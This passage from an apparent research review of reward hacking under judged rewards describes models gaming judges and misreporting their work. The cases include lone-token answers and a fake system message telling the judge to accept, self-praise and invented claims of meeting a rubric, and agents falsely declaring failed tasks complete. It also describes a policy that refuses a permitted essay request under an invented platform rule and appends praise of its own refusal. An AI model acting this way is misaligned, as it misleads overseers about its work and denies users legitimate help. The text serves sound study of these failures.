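The paper's reward figures suggest that the agent's declarations doubled because more attempts reached an end, not because it became readier to claim success. If attempts that timed out or crashed count as zero, the average reward on SWE-bench rose from 0.19 to 0.33. Among attempts that finished and received a score, it fell from 0.652 to 0.541. Dividing the first average by the second gives the share of attempts that finished, which was about 29% before training (0.19 / 0.652) and 61% after it (0.33 / 0.541). On these figures, the agent made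 about two declarations per finished attempt both before and after training, as expected if the software that runs the agent prompts it to confirm that the task is complete.

The paper's benchmark table lists somewhat higher success rates, 23.7% and 35.7%, for what appear to be the same two agents. At those rates, the share of finished attempts would have risen from 36% to 66%, a rise that still accounts for most of the increase in declarations.

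The share of attempts that finished but failed also rose after training, from about 10% to 28%. Before training, 29% of attempts finished and 19% succeeded. After training, 61% finished and 33% succeeded. If finished attempts ended with a declaration, the agent declared failed work complete nearly three times as often, even though it also succeeded more often. Raoof and colleagues attribute the lower success rate among finished attempts to harder tasks on which the agent used to run out of time, so the increase doesn't mean that the agent became a worse judge of its own work.

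The scoring rule gives an agent a reason to finish even when it has doubts. An attempt that times out scores zero, whereas a finished attempt with a 20% chance of passing the tests has an expected reward of 0.2. A checker that does not score the final report can therefore still encourage an agent to declare its work complete, because the agent has to end the attempt to earn a reward.

None of this measures confidence, because a cautious agent has to make the same tool call as a confident one and may fill its final report with warnings. The paper doesn't count overclaims or measure the length of final reports. The average message grew from 205 to 243 tokens, but this figure covers every message in the attempt. The paper also doesn't count declarations in the freelancer run, so it offers no comparison between the two rewards. That run's share of finished attempts probably changed little, from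 about 42% to 45% if its reward figures all come from the finance benchmark.

Raoof and colleagues cite the growing share of declarations as evidence against gaming. They argue that this growth doesn't fit an agent that has learned to stop early for an easy reward. The argument is weak, because an agent that stopped early would make fewer other calls, which would also raise the share of declarations. The length of the attempts and the results on new tasks are better evidence. On the 100 SWE-bench tasks, the trained agent solved 18 that it had previously failed and failed only one that it had previously solved.

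### What else differed between the runs

Every habit in the table moved in opposite directions in the two runs, except total conversation length, which hardly changed in the freelancer run. The reward may not explain these differences, because the tasks differed too. Writing a short function to a precise specification may call for different habits from doing a freelance job, even under the same reward.

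The measurements also come from different benchmarks. The starting agent wrote 0.63 self-correction phrases per attempt on SWE-bench and 19.7 in the freelancer run's evaluation, and a habit that occurs about 20 times per attempt has much more room to shrink than one that occurs less than once. The freelancer-trained agent's count fell by 59% and the test-trained agent's rose by 81%, but the freelancer-trained agent still wrote seven times as many of these phrases. Raoof and colleagues also evaluated the starting agent for the freelancer comparison months before that training run, so the evaluation setup may have changed in between.

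The amount of training may also have differed. The analysis of behavior during training covers about 11,000 attempts from the test run and 53,000 from the freelancer run. If the freelancer run was longer, some of the difference between the agents could come from how much each had changed during training.

Raoof and colleagues attribute the expansion to difficulty, not to the type of grader. On their account, the test reward stayed well below its maximum and was hard to raise, so the agent gained most by working on each problem more thoroughly. This is plausible, since extra effort raises the reward only when it turns some failures into successes. But the runs began with similar average rewards, 0.47 and 0.54, so initial difficulty alone does not explain why one agent expanded and the other became more economical. The rewards then rose by different amounts, and that difference is partly a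 result of what each agent learned.

One of the paper's checks also makes it less certain that the expansion caused the gains. Raoof and colleagues evaluated three near-replicates of the test run to see how much its scores varied. One, which they label a 10-step variant, scored 35.67% on the SWE-bench tasks, the same as the main agent from step 45. If the label means ten updates, most of the improvement came early, before much of the growth in reasoning and activity. The check covers only benchmark scores, so it doesn't show whether the habits would recur in a second run.

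Other runs in the project show that neither reward curve is specific to one type of grader. The paper reports that the average reward rose steadily from 0.21 to 0.46 on a source of real bug fixes but stalled at 0.14 on a source of programming contests. LAION, one of the organizations behind the project, later trained the same starting model on a source named methods2test-large, which suggests unit tests. The average reward rose from about 0.43 to 0.70 without a collapse before LAION canceled the run.

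The collapse may not even be typical of pymethods2test. A later run, which produced the model *lrboost-80-8B*, used a larger version of that source and a changed training objective. Its smoothed average reward peaked at 0.52 on the 80th and last update. Another run from the same starting model, *a3-rl-DCAgent_exp_rpt_unitsyn-python-large*, used a source that also seems to consist of unit tests. Its reward never exceeded 0.08 and was zero by the tenth update. Because results differed this much among runs that probably all used tests, comparing a single source for each kind of reward cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

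In LAION's figures, the average reward rose by 27 percentage points, but pass@8, the share of tasks solved in at least one of eight attempts, rose only from 81% to 88%. The agent became much more reliable on tasks that it could already solve in one of eight attempts, and gained less on tasks that it had failed in all eight. Pass@8 can fall when training narrows the agent's search and eliminates a useful approach. It did not fall here, although an average over many tasks can hide such losses.

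A clean comparison would start every run from the same checkpoint and use the same tasks, with results that both code and a judge can assess. Some runs would take their reward from tests, others from a judge that reads only the final report, and others from a judge that reads the trajectory. The researchers would set the judges' thresholds so that the judges initially accept the same share of attempts as the tests, because that share determines how large the advantages are. They would repeat the design with easy tasks and hard tasks to learn how much of any expansion comes from a reward that is hard to raise. Additional runs would use test results with random errors added at the judge's false positive and false negative rates. If a habit grew under the real judge but not under the error-prone tests, the cause would be the judge's preferences rather than its error rate. Each condition would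 need several runs, since habits can drift by chance. All the agents would then attempt the same new tasks under the same time limit. The researchers would count overclaims, words in the final report, executed checks and distinct approaches, and compare the agents after equal amounts of training and at equal success rates.

### The same tasks under three rewards

Agent World Model meets the most important of these conditions because it varies the reward on one set of tasks. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write 1,000 small software environments, such as an online shop or a travel service. Each has its own database and a set of tools for the agent to call. Each task also has a program that compares the database before and after the attempt, so the same task can receive either a programmatic or a judged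 reward.

Wang, Xu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 3,315 tasks from 526 of the environments, with 16 attempts per task. They compared three ways of deciding the reward. The judge-only reward came from a language model that read the trajectory. The code-only reward was 1 if the database changes and the final answer passed the program's checks, and 0 otherwise. For the code-informed reward, a judge read both the trajectory and the program's findings, then gave 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 for anything else.

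They then tested the agents on three benchmarks not used in training. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls functions correctly, τ²-bench has the agent serve simulated customers, and MCP-Universe has it use real online tools. All scores are percentages.

| Agent | Reward in training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench, pass@1 | τ²-bench, pass@4 | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None (starting model) | 54.92 | 15.83 | 34.89 | 6.15 |
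| 4B | Judge only | 51.92 | 15.65 | 35.97 | 6.70 |
| 4B | Code only | 55.66 | 14.93 | 32.01 | 6.15 |
| 4B | Code-informed judge | 64.50 | 22.57 | 43.89 | 6.70 |
| 8B | None (starting model) | 53.83 | 26.44 | 50.72 | 6.70 |
| 8B | Judge only | 55.46 | 26.44 | 52.52 | 10.62 |
| 8B | Code only | 60.00 | 29.59 | 52.88 | 5.59 |
| 8B | Code-informed judge | 65.94 | 33.45 | 55.40 | 11.17 |
| 14B | None (starting model) | 61.25 | 36.69 | 55.40 | 8.38 |
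| 14B | Judge only | 65.44 | 31.03 | 55.76 | 10.62 |
| 14B | Code only | 65.04 | 29.50 | 53.60 | 8.38 |
| 14B | Code-informed judge | 70.18 | 39.03 | 57.19 | 12.29 |

The code-informed judge produced the best or joint-best score in every column at every size. Wang, Xu and colleagues describe judge-only training as the weakest and code-only training as an improvement on it, but the judge-only agent scored higher in eight of the 12 comparisons between the two. Code-only training did better on BFCLv3 for the two smaller models and on τ²-bench for the 8B model. Many of the gaps are small. The MCP-Universe percentages fit a total of 179 tasks, so even the largest gap there, between 10.62% and 5.59%, would amount to 19 solved tasks against ten. Judge-only and code-only training each left the 14B agent worse at τ²-bench on a single attempt than before training.

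The code-informed judge's success came partly from better information and partly from partial credit, which the code-only reward did not give. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so an attempt that scores 0.1 when all the others score 0 gets the same advantage as if it had scored 1. On tasks that the agent never fully solves, it can therefore learn from partial credit but not from a code-only reward. In the training logs, between 24% and 28% of tasks, depending on the model's size, never had a successful attempt.

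The main text compares the three rewards only by benchmark scores. It doesn't report how often each agent falsely claimed success, how long its final reports were or how often it checked its work. Two agents with nearly the same score, such as the 14B agents with 65.44% and 65.04% on BFCLv3, could differ greatly in these habits. The agents of each size began as the same model and trained on the same tasks, so measuring the habits in their attempts would supply much of the evidence that the OpenThoughts-Agent comparison lacks.

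The two τ²-bench columns allow a rough comparison of how much the agents' attempts varied. With four attempts instead of one, the judge-only agents' scores rose by 20.3, 26.1 and 24.7 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. The code-only agents' scores rose by 17.1, 23.3 and 24.1 points. Smaller gains for the code-only agents would be expected if a programmatic reward narrows the search across attempts more than a judged one does. But the differences are small, and each score appears to come from one training run. The gain also depends on how often the agent succeeds on its first attempt. The code-informed 14B agent had the highest score on both measures but gained only 18.2 points, close to the starting model's 18.7.

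Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested the code-informed judge's consistency by having it assess 100 trajectories five times each. Pairs of verdicts on the same trajectory agreed 95.5% of the time with GPT-5.1 as the judge and 88.1% with the open-weight model Qwen3.5. High agreement means there is little random noise, but it does not rule out bias, because a judge that always favored confident reports would also give consistent verdicts.

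One benchmark result reflects a tendency in the agent's behavior, although it concerns the format of tool calls and not the three ways of judging success. After training with the code-informed judge, the 8B agent's score in BFCLv3's hallucination category fell from 76.4% to 70.8%, even though its overall score rose by 12 points. Wang, Xu and colleagues suspect another part of the reward, a programmatic rule that ended an attempt with a score of −1 if a tool call had the wrong format. They think this rule always encouraged the agent to use a tool and penalized it for refusing. The 4B agent's score in the category hardly changed, and the 14B agent's rose slightly.

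## Experiments on which of a judge's flaws a model exploits

The benchmark scores from Agent World Model don't show which of a judge's preferences the agents learned to satisfy. Real judges have many preferences, and researchers rarely have an exact measure of quality to compare with the scores. They have made more progress with models that write a single answer, where they can plant a known bias in a judge or measure its existing flaws before training starts.

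### Planting a known bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues built CHERRL, a training environment in which two judges compute each reward. A clean judge scores the answer against a rubric for the task. A biased judge looks for one feature and returns 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The model receives the sum:

reward = clean score + 0.5 × bias bonus.

The bonus is large relative to the clean scores, which range from 0 to 1. The training logs record the clean score and the bonus separately, so readers can tell whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from the bonus. The clean judge is a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, and may have its own biases. When two of the researchers graded a sample of answers by hand, their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

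The researchers tried four biases. The judge favored particular words, such as "empower" or a closing "feel free"; a warm tone, such as a blessing or a reassuring farewell; self-praise, such as a postscript saying that the answer meets the user's needs; or a three-part format. For each bias, they used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B with the biased judge on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and on HealthBench, which consists of health questions.

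Onset is the training step at which the model has clearly begun to exploit the bias. By that step, two signals must each have reached a threshold: the average gap between the full reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers that show the favored feature. A gap of 0.10, for example, means that a fifth of all answers earn the bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues smoothed both signals over five steps, tried 12 combinations of thresholds, and chose the onset step that those combinations produced most often.

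| Tasks | Bias | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset (step) | Test score after biased training | Test score after unbiased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 |
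| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | – | None | – | – |
| HealthBench | Format | – | None | – | – |

In two of the eight settings, the model never learned to exploit the bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the favored behavior was too rare in those settings. Models seldom end with a blessing when following instructions or use a rigid three-part layout when answering medical questions. They think longer training might have led the model to find both behaviors.

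Models trained on HealthBench were also tested on it, and those trained on VerInstruct were tested on IFBench, another test of instruction following. Every model that exploited a bias scored lower than one trained without the bonus. Self-praise lowered scores the most, by about 10 points on IFBench and 11 on HealthBench. The models that learned a warm tone or favored words still scored slightly higher on HealthBench than Qwen3-4B's 42.8 before training.

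A test graded by another language model can fail to show the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model from VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the model trained without a bias scored 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same habits.

### Why the model found some biases sooner

Wang, Hao and colleagues explain why the model began exploiting some features sooner than others by how closely each feature accompanied good work early in training. They measured this with the odds ratio, counting an answer as successful if its clean score exceeded 0.5. For example, if 20% of successful answers and 30% of the others contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.20/0.80) / (0.30/0.70), or about 0.58. That is close to the measured values for self-praise, which the model was slowest to exploit. The three biases that it began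 exploiting within 120 steps had ratios between 0.91 and 1.09. They propose that training on the clean score already makes such features more common, or at least doesn't discourage them, so the model produces them often enough for the bonus to reinforce them.

The pattern is suggestive but weak. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is about −0.83, just short of statistical significance with so few runs, and it depends heavily on self-praise. Wang, Hao and colleagues repeated two of the settings, words on HealthBench and format on VerInstruct, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both sizes, the format bias had the higher odds ratio (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87), yet the model took about 180 to 190 steps longer to exploit it. The researchers report that the inverse relationship held at every bonus size, but these two comparisons contradict it.

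The arithmetic of group comparisons also suggests that the odds ratio is only part of the explanation. The bonus adds 0.5 to the difference in score between answers with and without the feature, whatever the odds ratio is. If self-praising answers scored 0.1 lower with the clean judge, they would still score 0.4 higher with the bonus. The odds ratio also leaves out how common the feature is initially, which is how the researchers explained the two runs without any gaming.

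In five of the six runs, the favored behavior increased by at least 40% within 100 steps of the habit's onset. The exception was the three-part format, whose share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whereas the favored words on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. Making the bonus larger or smaller hardly changed how fast the format spread.

To find out why, the researchers asked the untrained Qwen3-4B to produce each pattern, 300 times per bias. It succeeded every time with words, 98.7% of the time with tone and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% of the time with format. A model that often fails to produce a pattern earns the bonus less reliably, so the pattern should spread more slowly. Still, only one pattern was hard to produce, and the model exploited it in only one set of tasks. That pattern's layout may also have conflicted with formats that the instructions required.

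Qwen3-4B could adopt the warm tone almost perfectly when asked, yet it never exploited the tone bias on VerInstruct. Predicting which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit therefore requires measuring what the model does without being asked.

### What probing a judge can reveal

Researchers had already found serious flaws in judges without training a model against them. They used static probes, in which they give a judge a worthless answer and record whether the judge accepts it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe how they began running such probes after one of their training runs collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", because the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them.

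Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such answers, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions. Each judge also saw the correct answer and only had to decide whether the response matched it. The share of worthless answers accepted on each judge's worst combination of answer and question set was 53.6% for GPT-4o, 57.7% for Claude 4 and 90.9% for Qwen2.5-72B. Larger judges weren't always safer. On average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of the worthless answers, while the 7-billion-parameter version accepted 12.6%.

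Hiding the question, so that the judge saw only the response and the correct answer, cut the 72B model's average rate on grade-school math from 87.6% to zero. On a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Retraining judges on ordinary examples plus 20,000 opening sentences labeled as wrong answers brought the rate close to zero everywhere.

A static probe measures what a judge would accept, but not whether a model in training would ever try it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to judge math answers more accurately, then trained models against both the original and the fine-tuned judge. After about 450 updates, the model trained against the fine-tuned judge began to submit a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish, and the judge accepted them. The model trained against the original judge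 did neither, even though that judge had accepted "{" and similar symbols in 24% of probes and gibberish in 21%. Huang and colleagues guessed that the model wasn't strong enough to exploit the original judge.

### Combining the judge's errors with the model's habits

Lyu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. Training can reinforce a trick only when the model tries it and the judge accepts it. They define a trick's exposure as the share of the starting model's answers that use it, multiplied by the judge's false positive rate for it. They collected 256 answers per update, so they multiply exposure by 256 to get the expected number of times the trick earns a reward in each update.

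The table shows this calculation for two of their training runs, both with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct as the judge. Each run tested two tricks against each other.

| Run | Trick | Share of starting answers | Judge accepts | Rewards per update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Exploited first, at step 60 |
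| A | "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems" | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Not exploited |
| B | "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems" | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Exploited first, at step 60 |
| B | A fake system message that orders the judge to accept | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Not exploited |

Exposure correctly predicted which flaw the model would exploit in both runs. In run A, probing only the judge would have led to the wrong prediction, the "theorems" answer, because the judge accepted it more often. In run B, sampling only the model would have wrongly predicted the fake system message, because the model wrote it more often.

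A model of this size rarely uses these tricks on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, used any of the 14 tricks the researchers tracked. They therefore fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with answers that used the tricks. In the main experiment, each trick made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these percentages among the tricks from one fine-tuned model to the next. This let them change how often the model tried a trick without changing the judge's error rate.

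The main experiment had 36 training runs and seven judges. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, hard or easy problems, and three starting models. Nine more tested the other three judges on hard problems, and the last three used models whose fine-tuning had not included the tricks. Every ten updates, the model answered 100 problems twice. Lyu and colleagues counted a trick as exploited once the share of wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

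The model exploited at least one trick in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first trick it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the trick's frequency multiplied by the judge's false positive rate on it. That trick had the highest false positive rate in only six of the runs and was the model's most frequent trick in only two. In five runs, it was highest on neither measure.

Static probes still help predict whether a model will exploit a given trick at all. If one exploited trick and one unexploited trick are picked at random from the 24 runs with the original four judges, the judge's false positive rate is higher for the exploited trick about 94% of the time, and exposure is higher about 97% of the time. A developer can therefore rule out many tricks by probing the judge, but needs samples from the model to rank the rest.

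Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. The onset step was about 280 divided by the number of rewards per update, which gives step 84 for the winning trick in run A, though exploitation actually began at step 60. Runs A and B belong to a further set of six runs in which the researchers planted only two tricks, at a combined 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in all six. In four other runs, a rule rejected one trick, and exposure correctly predicted the winner among the rest in three.

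The same account explains the result that puzzled Huang and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues trained identical starting models against both the original judge and the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original on only 13%, so every trick of this kind had lower exposure under the original. On hard problems, the model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned judge was still more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%.

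### Only hard problems led to exploitation

Among the runs with planted tricks, the model exploited a trick in 12 of the 21 on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy problems. The original model had solved each hard problem in one or two of eight attempts, and each easy problem in five to seven. Early in training, the judges were equally lenient in both groups, accepting 14.7% of the answers that used a trick. But honest answers earned fewer rewards on hard problems, so each successful trick had an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. The mix of problem sources also differed between the groups, which may account for some of the gap in exploitation.

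Exposure describes only the start of training. In six runs, the model learned another trick after the first, and each time the judge accepted the new trick more often, as expected from the arithmetic of group comparisons. In one run, the model had settled on "{" by step 40. By step 50 it had also learned "Thought process:", which had replaced "{" by step 300.

The evidence is limited mainly by its scale, since it comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters answering math problems with whole-number solutions. That model exploited nothing in the three runs without planted tricks. Newer judges may also have fewer flaws that are easy to exploit. Lyu and colleagues probed two judges from 2026. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B still accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems but little else, and Qwen3.8-27B accepted each trick on at most 1.5% of problems.

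Comparisons of tricks by exposure within one training setup also may not hold in another. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 training runs on programming tasks with flawed checkers. A model that gamed the checker more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point of gaming it in half its attempts. The order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of attempts per task all affected how long this took.

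### A starting habit that nobody planted on purpose

Models can pick up exploitable habits by accident when they imitate other models. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, prepared a model in two ways before training it against a rubric judge on science questions. In one version, the model imitated complete answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize its score. In the other, the model wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each next word. Both versions then went through the same reinforcement learning with the same judge.

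After 600 updates, the version that had imitated complete answers referred to the rubric or vouched for its own work in 75.2% of its responses, according to a keyword search, compared with 1.7% for the second version. When asked to derive a formula from statistical physics, the first version described a derivation without giving one, stated that its response met the rubric criteria, and received a perfect score. The second version wrote out formulas and received 0.648. When the researchers told the judge not to give credit for such claims and had it regrade the flagged responses, the first version's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second version's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

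Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that some of the larger model's answers contained claims of compliance, which the smaller model copied and the judge then rewarded. They didn't test this explanation separately, and the two methods of preparation differ in other ways. But the explanation is consistent with exposure, and it may reconcile the result with CHERRL, where self-praise took more than 450 steps to become common. A habit that emerges slowly from one starting model can dominate if another starting model already has it. When Wang, Shi and colleagues removed the instruction to maximize the score in another run, the model still gamed the judge, this time by submitting outlines of answers without the content.

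### What these results suggest for agents

None of these experiments trained an agent, so applying their results to final reports is an inference. But both accounts suggest that an agent would readily learn to make confident claims of completion. "The refund has been processed" is as easy to write after a failure as after a success, so difficulty shouldn't slow the habit down. Such claims also accompany real success. If an agent ended 90% of its successful attempts and 45% of its failed ones with a claim of completion, the odds ratio would be 11, ten times the highest value in CHERRL.

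Both factors in exposure also seem to be present already. Advani found that customer-service agents falsely claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks. Failures were a minority, so these claims made up about a tenth of all attempts, several times the share of any trick in runs A and B. The proportion of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% to 79% across models, which suggests that some agents could learn the habit from the same judge much faster than others. On the judge's side, three models that read the trajectories of failed attempts rated those with confident wording as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete, on a scale of 0 to 1, than those in which the agent admitted failure.

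Task difficulty should matter too, because false claims become more common only if the judge accepts them more often than it accepts attempts overall. The airline agents succeeded in 78% of attempts, so a judge that accepted most of those successes but only 30% of the false claims would discourage such claims. The same judge could encourage them in an agent that succeeded in 10% of attempts.

One reason for caution is that the tricks in the math experiments replaced the whole answer, while an agent's false claim usually comes at the end of a real attempt, and a careful judge can check the record of that attempt. Another is that Advani found false claims in only 3% of failures on telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the state of the system independently. That was a single set of tasks with 15 such cases, but if checking discourages false claims, it would lower exposure before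 training begins.

The later takeovers in the math experiments suggest that an agent may eventually replace bare claims of success with claims that a judge accepts more often, such as a detailed but invented account of the tests it ran. The agent would need to produce such accounts occasionally for training to reinforce them, so they should appear later than the bare claims.

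## Experiments on confident claims and long reports under judged rewards

Developers who train on a judge's scores usually don't know the judge's flaws. To find out what models learn from such judges, researchers have trained single-answer models on the judges' scores and had a second, more careful grader assess the same answers. Research on judges of agents has so far mostly measured how often those judges accept failed attempts, without training an agent on their verdicts.

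### Human evaluators and wrong answers

In an influential early experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict people's ratings and then scores the policy's answers. A group of people served as the second grader of these answers.

In the main task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes per question to decide which option was correct. In a second task, another model wrote programs to solve competition problems. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

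Training made the evaluators more likely to approve an answer but hardly changed how often the answers were correct. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | General human preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
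| Questions | Human ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could still pass every test that a student wrote. However, its reward came from a checker that ran only the two easiest tests for each problem, not from a judge. Wen and colleagues had noticed that the students relied on a few simple tests, and they designed the checker to imitate this. The model exploited the gaps in the checker's tests, and the students' own tests had similar gaps.

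Later work has weakened the evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, because they made the training setup unrealistic and very easy to game. When they corrected the bugs in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. They still accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. A reader's comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum post about the critique, reports that Wen considers the setup realistic, but the commenter disagrees with him. While the dispute is unresolved, the table is better evidence of what a badly flawed reward can do than of what RLHF usually does.

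### Two ways for a rubric score to mislead

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, using language models as judges. Each question had its own rubric of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share that the judge marked as met. A high score could be misleading if the judge credited a criterion that the answer didn't meet, or if the rubric omitted a fault that made the answer worse.

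To isolate the judge's mistakes, the researchers had a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) apply the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 updates, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker judge about as much as the 7-billion-parameter one did.

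The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. In 36% of the mistakes, the answer met only some parts of the criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a loosely related statement in place of the required one. If judges of agents make similar mistakes, they will give vague reports too much credit. For example, "I tested the login routes" could earn full credit under a criterion that requires the agent to name each route and give the result of each test.

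To isolate the rubric's omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues used the medical model they had trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without a rubric. The trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie.

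The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what the training improved and what it damaged.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

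Overall quality fell less with a more accurate judge. On medical questions, it fell by about 2.3 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by about 1 point with GPT-OSS-120B. On science questions, it fell by about 1.7 and 0.3 points, respectively.

### Why rewarding statements lengthens answers

By weight, 90.2% of the criteria rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded the absence of a fault, such as a false statement.

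A small example shows why this favors long answers. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Nine each require a particular statement, and the tenth requires that the answer contain nothing false. Suppose also that adding a sentence has a 10% chance of supplying a required statement and a 10% chance of introducing a false one. If everything in the answer is true so far, the expected gain and the expected loss are both 0.01, so they cancel out. But the answer can fail the tenth criterion only once, so after the first false statement, each further sentence of this kind has an expected gain of 0.01 and no expected loss. Many of the answers in the experiment probably contained a false statement even before training began, since the starting model earned only 36% of the weight assigned to factual correctness.

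The trained model's behavior fits this account. Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Its score on the presence-based criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5% of the possible weight, while its score on the absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The score for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4% of their possible weight.

Mahmoud and colleagues also followed each prompt through training, so that differences in prompt difficulty wouldn't distort the comparison. When the model met more of a prompt's presence-based criteria, its answer tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and make more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false was uncorrelated with the number of these criteria met (−0.01). The model therefore seems to make more errors because it makes more claims, not because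 each claim is less reliable. The researchers didn't vary the mix of criteria during training, so they couldn't confirm that the mix caused the growth.

### Judges that reason before they score

One remedy for judges' careless mistakes is to have them reason before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tried this with single-answer models on a broad range of user requests. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. Some of these smaller judges scored immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned by imitating the reference judge's.

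The two kinds of judge were about equally accurate on a fixed set of answers. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the reference judge, an immediate judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9. But the two kinds had very different effects when used as rewards. Policies trained on immediate judges eventually got nearly the maximum score from those judges, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Neither giving the judge rubrics written by the reference judge nor penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point prevented it. Policies trained on reasoning judges kept improving on the reference score, slowly for 700 to 1,000 updates and then much faster.

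That improvement was also gaming, at least in the policy Liu and colleagues examined most closely, which started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to be successful. The policy refused, citing a platform rule against writing essays. It then added a line marking the end of its response, an assessment praising the refusal, and an invented rule banning exactly this request. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its answers and found the same strategy throughout.

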